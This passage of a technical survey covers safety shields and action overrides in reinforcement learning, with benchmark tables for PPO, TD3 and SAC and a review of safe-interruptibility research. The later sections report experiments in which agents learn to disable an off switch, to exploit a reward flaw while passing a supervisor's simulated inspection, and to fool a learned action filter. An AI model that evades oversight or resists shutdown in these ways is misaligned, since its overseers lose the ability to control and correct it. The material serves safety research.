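Krasowski and colleagues test all four records they distinguish, which are naive, adaption penalty (here a constant deduction), safe action, and the last two combined. The naive and adaption-penalty records produce proposed-action updates. None of the four definitions specifies a log-probability, so with PPO the safe-action record could be paired with the log-probability of either the proposed action or the safe one. Both pairings bias the gradient, as the three-action problem showed.

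They recommend training on the agent's proposed action with a penalty where possible, and training on the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, because the shield's substitute may be an action that PPO's current policy would rarely choose.

Policy-gradient theory supports this advice, but not all of the reasoning behind it. With a fixed shield, replacement and projection are not a problem for on-policy algorithms as long as the update uses the agent's proposed actions, because the shield does not change their distribution. The paper warns that there might be a problem because both methods change the distribution of executed actions. It also leaves open whether the gradient needs a correction or whether a penalty is enough. A stochastic policy that records its proposals needs no correction, and a penalty would not provide one, because it changes the objective and leaves any bias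 in place.

A penalty does help with action aliasing. The paper's appendix shows that with replacement, every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same average reward and the same distribution of next states, because the substitute does not depend on the proposal. With projection, only proposals that share a nearest safe action have the same outcome. So without a penalty, the agent learns even less from replacement than from projection about how to improve an unsafe proposal.

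### Results on the quadrotor

The table gives the average reward of the trained agents, followed by the intervention rate in percent. Rewards closer to zero are better. (The published reward formula only gives values between 0 and 1, so the code probably subtracts a constant.)

| Shield and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, proposed | −0.39 / 23 | −0.13 / 2 | −0.19 / 12 | −0.15 / 5 |
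| Random replacement, penalized | −0.28 / 10 | −0.11 / 0 | −0.21 / 13 | −0.15 / 5 |
| Random replacement, executed | −0.43 / 86 | −0.42 / 82 | −0.18 / 7 | −0.15 / 5 |
| Random replacement, both | −0.36 / 41 | −0.38 / 32 | −0.21 / 6 | −0.16 / 5 |
| Failsafe replacement, proposed | −0.27 / 27 | −0.34 / 41 | −0.26 / 5 | −0.21 / 17 |
| Failsafe replacement, penalized | −0.31 / 8 | −0.19 / 1 | −0.20 / 5 | −0.17 / 4 |
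| Projection, proposed | −0.31 / 47 | −0.34 / 46 | −0.25 / 26 | −0.20 / 52 |
| Projection, penalized | −0.33 / 44 | −0.24 / 2 | −0.22 / 26 | −0.19 / 49 |
| Projection, executed | −0.44 / 68 | −0.44 / 74 | −0.21 / 28 | −0.19 / 49 |
| Projection, both | −0.39 / 57 | −0.35 / 16 | −0.21 / 28 | −0.20 / 49 |

Recording the executed action gave PPO its worst reward under both random replacement and projection, with continuous and with discrete actions. The loss of reward was sometimes small compared with the spread between runs, which had a standard deviation of around 0.1 in most other PPO settings. The effect on intervention rates was clearer. With random replacement and discrete actions, the shield overrode 2 percent of actions when PPO recorded its proposals and 82 percent when it recorded the substitutes.

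SAC scored almost the same however the actions were recorded, and TD3's scores varied little. This matches the ablation study with 880 agents, where recording the executed action severely hurt PPO's performance on the docking task but made no difference to SAC on the pendulum.

For continuous PPO with executed actions, the standard deviations of both the reward and the intervention rate round to zero, so all these agents apparently ended up behaving the same way. Perhaps the actions they proposed had drifted so far from the safe set that the shield was controlling the quadrotor, as seems to have happened in the docking experiments.

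With projection, recording the executed action improved TD3 from −0.25 to −0.21 and SAC from −0.20 to −0.19, but both versions of PPO fell to −0.44. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that recording the executed action helps with projection and hurts with replacement, but they base this on averages over all five algorithms, which don't show the difference between PPO and the others.

The penalty lowered PPO's intervention rate in all six comparisons and raised the reward in four. The smallest drop in interventions was for continuous PPO under projection, from 47 to 44 percent. This may be because, as noted earlier, constant penalties give little guidance when nearly all proposals are unsafe.

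PPO did worse than the off-policy algorithms even with a suitable record. With continuous actions, its best shielded result was −0.27, while TD3 reached −0.16 and SAC −0.15. With discrete actions, PPO reached −0.11, and DQN scored better than that under every form of replacement and projection. Part of this gap may come from the short training, since an off-policy algorithm can reuse old data many times while PPO discards it.

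Without a shield, trained continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC agents broke the safety rules at a rate of 94 to 96 percent and earned rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. Unshielded discrete PPO ended training with no violations and a reward of −0.11, as good as the best shielded version, so the shield's benefit for that agent was safety during training.

### Where the ranking changes

Krasowski and colleagues name replacement as the best approach based on an average over five algorithms, but the ranking doesn't hold for each of them. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites their benchmark for this ranking. When continuous PPO recorded its proposed actions, failsafe replacement scored best at −0.27, followed by projection at −0.31 and random replacement at −0.39. For discrete PPO, failsafe replacement was no better than projection.

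Masking's ranking varies even more. It gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, but left continuous PPO at −0.43, as low as executed-action training. PPO may have done badly because the box fits the quadrotor's safe actions poorly. The box must share its center with the full action range, so it can leave out many safe actions. A biased gradient can't explain PPO's result, because masking shrinks the action range by a fixed factor in each state, and that factor cancels out of the importance ratio.

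PPO worked on the pendulum in all but two cases, with average rewards between −0.06 and −0.15. In both exceptions, it recorded the executed action under projection, scoring −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones. Recording the executed action under random replacement reduced the reward little or not at all, with scores of −0.13 and −0.09.

This weakens one explanation for the quadrotor results. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that executed actions do more harm under replacement because a replacement usually lies further from the proposed action than a projection does. Distance matters, since the bias grows with the difference between the two actions' scores, but the bias also depends on how often the shield intervenes and on whether the substitute earns more or less than the baseline. On the pendulum, projection did worse than replacement, possibly because projection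 keeps recording actions on the boundary, while random replacement also records actions from inside the safe set, some of which are good enough to draw the policy back.

In both tasks the agent only has to stay near one point, and the safety check requires too much computation for systems with many state variables. The hyperparameters also differ between the tasks, so the tasks themselves may not have caused the changes in ranking. For example, PPO's clip range was 0.3 on the pendulum and 0.1 on the quadrotor, and PPO made 20 passes over each batch in one task and 30 in the other.

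### Two updates per batch in OptLayer

The "both" record has a relative in robotics that appeared to work well with an on-policy algorithm. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, used TRPO to train an industrial robot arm with six joints to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Their full method goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a movement for each joint.
2. A projection layer, OptLayer, finds the nearest movement that satisfies 36 constraints on the joints and 20 on collisions. It also computes a cost $c$, which measures how far the proposal exceeded these constraints.
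3. The arm executes the corrected movement and receives a reward $r$.
4. After collecting a batch, TRPO updates the policy on the proposed actions with the reward $r - c$.
5. TRPO then makes another update on the same batch, using the executed actions with the full reward $r$.

OptLayer is differentiable, but neither update passes a gradient through it. Simpler versions of the method leave out one of the updates, and the table shows how long each version took to reach an average reward of 700 in simulation, within a limit of 7,000 episodes:

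| Executed action | Action used in the update | Episodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed (no shield) | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Corrected | Corrected | Never | |
| Corrected | Proposed with penalty, then corrected | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The unshielded agent learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions, while the shielded agents never collided. Pham and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on a simpler version of the task, with a cake as the obstacle, and it didn't touch the cake in six hours.

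The two middle rows of the table differ only in which action TRPO learned from. As with PPO, training worked when the proposed action was recorded but failed when the corrected one was. Pham and colleagues believe that the corrections were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy TRPO was optimizing. They don't say how many seeds they used for this comparison, so the exact episode counts are less reliable than the finding that training on corrections failed.

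An accurate baseline may explain why adding an update on the corrected actions helped. That update is still an executed-action update, so it is biased even when added to a correct one. In the three-action problem, suppose that proposing $c$, the unsafe action, incurs a penalty of 1. The penalized proposed-action update is $(0.35, -0.09, -0.26)$ for any baseline. With 3 subtracted from every reward and a baseline of 0, the executed-action update is $(0.25, -0.55, 0.30)$. Their sum is $(0.60, -0.64, 0.04)$, which raises the logit of $c$ despite the penalty. With an exact baseline, the sum is $(0.60, -0.34, -0.26)$, a sensible direction that lowers the logit of $c$.

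The penalty probably keeps the damage small. It trains the policy to propose safe actions, and safe proposals are executed unchanged, so the additional update then mostly repeats the first one. The additional update still uses data collected before the first update, which no longer comes from the current policy. TRPO's limit on the size of each policy change should keep this mismatch small.

The experiment also does not show that the corrected actions caused the faster learning. The full method adds a penalty and makes twice as many updates per batch, and Pham and colleagues did not test the penalized proposal alone. The quadrotor benchmark included that test, though its "both" record adds the executed action only on steps with an override. PPO scored better with the penalized proposal alone than with both in all four comparisons. With random replacement and discrete actions, for example,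 the scores were −0.11 and −0.38. On the pendulum, the two records gave similar results. For an on-policy algorithm, it is safer to keep OptLayer's penalized update and drop the update on the corrected action.

### Environment or policy layer

OptLayer's projection could also have been the last layer of the policy network, with gradients passing through it. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared this design with treating the projection as part of the environment. The paper tested 13 variants of TD3 and SAC, all off-policy, on simulated robots with limits on torque or mechanical power, using ten seeds each.

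The table shows five of the TD3 variants. In the "mixed" variant, the critic learns from executed actions, but the policy update uses it to evaluate proposed actions. The last three rows use much smaller batches than usual because the policy layer was very slow.

| Robot | Mixed | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy layer | Policy layer, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torque limit | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
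| HalfCheetah, power limit | 4,108 | 5,826 | 6,787 | 7,053 | 7,306 |
| Hopper, power limit | 3,166 | 3,193 | 3,247 | 3,154 | 3,290 |
| Walker2d, power limit | 2,138 | 3,409 | 3,767 | 2,837 | 3,292 |

The policy layer did better on HalfCheetah, while projection in the environment did better on Walker2d. With penalties, the differences between them are no larger than the uncertainty in the averages. Kasaura and colleagues conclude that the layer does not justify its computing time, and they recommend trying SAC with projection in the environment first. Their scores come from the best version of each agent found during training, so they give little information about how stable the training was.

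The mixed variant has the problem described earlier for critics trained only on executed actions. PPO avoids this problem because its critic doesn't take an action as input.

Kasaura and colleagues also found a way to compute the executed policy's probabilities for α-projection, a shield from earlier work that moves an unsafe action in a straight line toward the center of the safe set and stops at the boundary. All proposed actions that end at the same boundary point lie on one line. For a Gaussian policy, the integral along that line has an exact formula, which the nearest-point projection generally lacks. PPO could use these probabilities in its importance ratio.

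However, the exact probabilities did not clearly help SAC. On HalfCheetah with normal batches, SAC scored 9,646 with α-projection, 9,448 with the projection in the environment, and 9,973 with the projection in the environment plus a penalty.

The newer *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does include PPO. It compares PPO and SAC with SHAC, an algorithm that computes gradients through a simulation of the task, using projection and the ray mask as shields. According to the paper, changing actions inside a stochastic policy is a problem because the algorithm relies on the actions' probabilities. For PPO and SAC, the paper therefore applies the shield after the policy's output, without passing information about the shielding to the learning algorithm, so both have to learn the dynamics of the shielded environment.

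## Overrides by a supervisor and what different algorithms learn from them

A shield with fixed rules checks only the state and the proposed action. A human supervisor, or a program that tests the agent's policy before letting it act, may consider more than these. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyze overrides of this broader kind. They find that, after long training, some algorithms learn to avoid overrides while others learn to act as if overrides never happened.

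### The modified-action process

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the environment receives whatever action the policy selects. A *modified-action Markov decision process* has one extra component, a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. The full process is

$$(\mathcal{S},\; \mathcal{A},\; P_S,\; P_A,\; R,\; \gamma)$$

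with states, actions, next-state probabilities, the new function, rewards and a discount factor. The new function turns the agent's policy into the executed policy, $\mu(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. Without overrides, it simply returns $\pi(a \mid s)$.

An action constraint fits this definition easily. If $\mathcal{A}^C(s)$ is the set of allowed actions and $Z$ is the total probability that the policy gives them, then

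$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}^C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is masking. Replacement fits too: in the three-action problem, $P_A(b \mid \pi, s) = \pi(b \mid s) + \pi(c \mid s)$.

Both examples use only the policy's probabilities in the current state, but $P_A$ takes the whole policy as input. A supervisor can therefore simulate what the agent would do in other states, or inspect the activations inside its neural network. The definition also covers changes that aren't meant as safety measures, such as a damaged motor or errors from compressing a network to fit small hardware.

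### Four objectives that no longer agree

Reinforcement learning algorithms define the best policy in different ways. These definitions lead to equally good policies in an ordinary Markov decision process, but Langlois and Everitt prove that they may not when a supervisor overrides the agent's actions.

*Reward maximization* looks for the policy with the highest actual return when overrides are in effect. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy, comparing their total returns and moving toward the better ones, without looking at individual actions.

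*Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. It requires action values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $a$ is the executed action. The function $P_A$ doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as in the process without overrides. The agent then proposes the action with the highest value, even if the supervisor will never allow it.

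The *policy value* objective replaces the best next action with the one that the policy would take:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Sarsa's objective is again for the agent to prefer the action with the highest value. With overrides, the next action $a'$ can be chosen in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's policy, so its equation again leaves out $P_A$ and its solution ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment received. It learns correct values for the executed policy, but it picks its own action as if the supervisor could not override it. Its choice therefore accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

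| Objective | Algorithm | Accounts for later overrides | Accounts for an override now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, next action from the agent's policy | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, next action from the executed policy | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

The last two columns correspond to two kinds of incentive. An agent that accounts for later overrides has an incentive to steer toward states where overrides reduce its reward less, for example by disabling an off switch. If it also accounts for overrides of its current action, it has an incentive to choose actions that don't trigger one, or to change its policy so that it passes the supervisor's inspection.

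### An objective without a solution

Langlois and Everitt use an example with one state and three actions to show that the objective of Empirical Sarsa can be self-contradictory. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2, whatever the policy. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, with a discount factor of 0.9. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with probability 1.

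Suppose the policy chooses action 1 or 3, with a probability below 1 for action 3. Nobody overrides it, and action 3 is worth between 2.8 and 10, depending on the exact probability. That is more than 2, so the agent should always choose action 3. But once it does, the supervisor executes action 2 at every later step, and the value of action 3 falls to $1 + 0.9 \cdot (-2) = -0.8$. Now action 1 is better. Giving action 2 some probability doesn't help, because action 1 is always worth more. No policy is therefore best according to its own values. (The published proof contains slips in its algebra, but the conclusion holds.)

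If a solution does exist, Empirical Sarsa converges to it, provided it keeps a separate value for each state and action, its policy becomes greedy over time, and every action is executed infinitely often in every state. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also require the last condition, which a strict safety shield violates. In the three-action problem, a Q-learner that records executed actions never updates its value for the unsafe action $c$, so whether it keeps proposing $c$ depends on the starting value rather than on experience. If that value starts at 3, the agent proposes $c$ indefinitely, but if it starts at 0, the agent soon prefers $a$.

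### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning generalizes an earlier one from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside or 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a human has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider fetching boxes more important.

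They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if no interruption ever occurred again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up the same aim for several agents that a supervisor can interrupt independently. For a single agent, the executed policy during training is

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

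Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the agent should be interrupted in state $s$, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over. The factor $\theta_t$ rises toward 1 during training, slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can also be made safely interruptible.

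### Experiments on oversight, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES. In their first task, which models oversight, the agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and it ends up in the other setting 10 percent of the time. It can then complete the job as intended, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 more in either setting. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets a reward of −3.

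The other two tasks are gridworlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In both, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. In the off-switch task, the direct route crosses a cell where the agent has a 50 percent chance of being stuck for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour over a button. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same gridworld, the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if uninterrupted, while the detour takes 12 and returns 38. An interrupted agent loses 100 over a full episode, so the direct route averages −29. Pressing the button therefore gives the highest average return, but the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

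In the whisky task, the agent can collect a small reward of 5 on its way to the goal by drinking whisky, after which most of its actions are random. Here the designers want the agent to take this change into account and walk around the whisky. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to speed up training and biased the random actions away from the goal, because purely random moves do little harm on a small grid.

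| Algorithm | Setting chosen under oversight | Return under oversight | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | Reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Once the trained agents stop exploring, the task's rules determine their returns. Completing the job as intended would return 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 oversight runs. The gridworld results come from 15 runs per algorithm according to the paper's figures, but 10 according to its appendix. In the off-switch task, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa kept alternating between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

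Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started with the intended behaviour because of how they break ties, then learned to abandon it. They could learn that exploiting the flaw in reality is worth 3 because exploration sometimes got them past the supervisor. With three actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, the simulated action differs from the preferred one about 7 percent of the time. Empirical Sarsa learned that the real job usually ends with an abort, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest return, which passes the supervisor's check but is not what the designers intended.

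Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low returns, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

No algorithm behaved as intended in both gridworlds. An algorithm that accounts for overrides avoids the whisky but disables the off-switch, while one that ignores them drinks the whisky and leaves the switch alone. A designer can get the intended behaviour in both tasks by choosing which action Q-learning records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the random behaviour becomes part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid drinking. In the off-switch task, Q-learning should keep recording the executed action.

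### Why the on-policy label does not settle it

Leike and colleagues compared A2C with Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, in runs of a million steps. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. In the whisky task, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update did not. Their explanation was that on-policy algorithms adapt to changes made to their behaviour, while off-policy algorithms learn what would be best if the agent could follow its policy freely.

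Langlois and Everitt reject this explanation because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. If "on-policy" means learning the value of the policy that produced the data, Virtual Sarsa stops being on-policy as soon as someone overrides it. Even under that definition, the label would not separate Empirical Sarsa from the evolution strategy, which respond differently to an override at the current step. The learning target is a better guide, since it shows whether an override's effects can enter the calculation.

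Two details in the experiments of Leike and colleagues support this. Rainbow ignored interruptions only after they changed the code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also made Rainbow use just one reward before relying on its value estimates. When it used three rewards, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the later rewards reflected the random actions that followed drinking it.

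### Where PPO belongs

None of these experiments included PPO, so its place among the four objectives is inferred from its update rule. If the shield's choice depends only on the state and the proposed action, the proposed-action update follows the gradient of the shielded return, which is the objective of reward maximization. PPO improves this return in small steps and may stop at a local optimum, but it has the same incentive as an evolution strategy to account for current and future overrides.

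An executed-action update most closely resembles Empirical Sarsa. Its returns include the effects of later overrides, but at the current step it credits the executed action as if the agent had chosen it. The resemblance is loose because the expected update also depends on the baseline and on how often the shield produces each action. Strictly speaking, the update optimizes none of the four objectives.

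Overrides therefore affect what PPO learns whether it records the proposed action or the executed one. In the off-switch task, the agent decides whether to press the button before anyone has interfered, when the two actions are still the same. The return that follows includes the effect of any interruption, whichever action PPO stores later. A2C's behaviour fits this account and is the closest available evidence for PPO. Recording the executed action removes the influence of overrides in Q-learning, but in PPO it leaves that influence in place and adds a bias.

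Leaving overridden steps out of the update would not remove the overrides' influence either. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes leaving them out as typical for policy-gradient methods. As with SafeExplorer's recovery controller, this is correct if the agent's proposed action had no effect on what happened. But the steps before the override stay in the batch, and their returns still include its consequences. Removing every interrupted episode would remove those steps too, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to add a bias of its own.

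The conclusion about proposed actions changes when the supervisor examines the whole policy. In the oversight task, suppose the agent chooses reality and completes the job there. If it becomes one percentage point more likely to exploit the flaw in simulation, it gains 0.001 per episode from ending up in simulation by chance, but loses 0.045 because the supervisor aborts more real jobs. The true gradient therefore discourages exploiting in simulation. An update based on proposed actions encourages it, because the supervisor's test run is not a recorded step and only the gain appears in the data. PPO would probably end up choosing the simulation and exploiting the flaw there, as Empirical Sarsa did.

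Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a separate problem with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The supervisor executed each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(-3\pi(a))$, so the action the agent was most likely to choose was the least likely to be executed. REINFORCE ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work. An update based on the proposed action could learn nothing here, because the executed action depends on the agent's probabilities and not on which action it sampled.

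### Whether the agent should account for the shield

If the shield stays on after training, the agent will receive the shielded return, so the designer wants an unbiased gradient of that return. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent in a modified-action process generally does worse if it ignores how the overrides work. Similarly, an agent with a worn motor should learn to work around it.

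An agent that learns to account for a supervisor can also learn to get around it. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. This risk is much lower with a verified shield that the agent can't switch off than with a classifier that makes mistakes or a human with a button.

If the shield is removed after training, the shielded return is the wrong target. The warehouse robot would stay inside even though nobody interrupts it anymore. An agent can also come to depend on its shield, as some of the docking agents did. An off-policy learner avoids part of this problem. Ma and colleagues, for example, let a language model correct SAC's actions during training and store the corrected actions. Their proof that SAC still reaches the best policy assumes that the guided policy is at least as good as the agent's own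 in every state. A shield that gives up reward for safety may not meet that condition.

PPO could in principle estimate the unshielded return by weighting later rewards with the ratios $\pi/\mu$ of the steps in between. Such weighting requires the shield to let every action through some of the time. A supervisor who interrupts a robot because of rain can allow this, but a shield that prevents crashes usually cannot.

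An agent that learns to ignore its shield may still be unsafe without it. The agent learns what the unshielded environment rewards, so it avoids a dangerous action only if the reward discourages it. If the shield always blocks that action, the agent never experiences the consequences, so the designer has to discourage the action in another way, such as with an intervention penalty, and then test the agent with the shield off.
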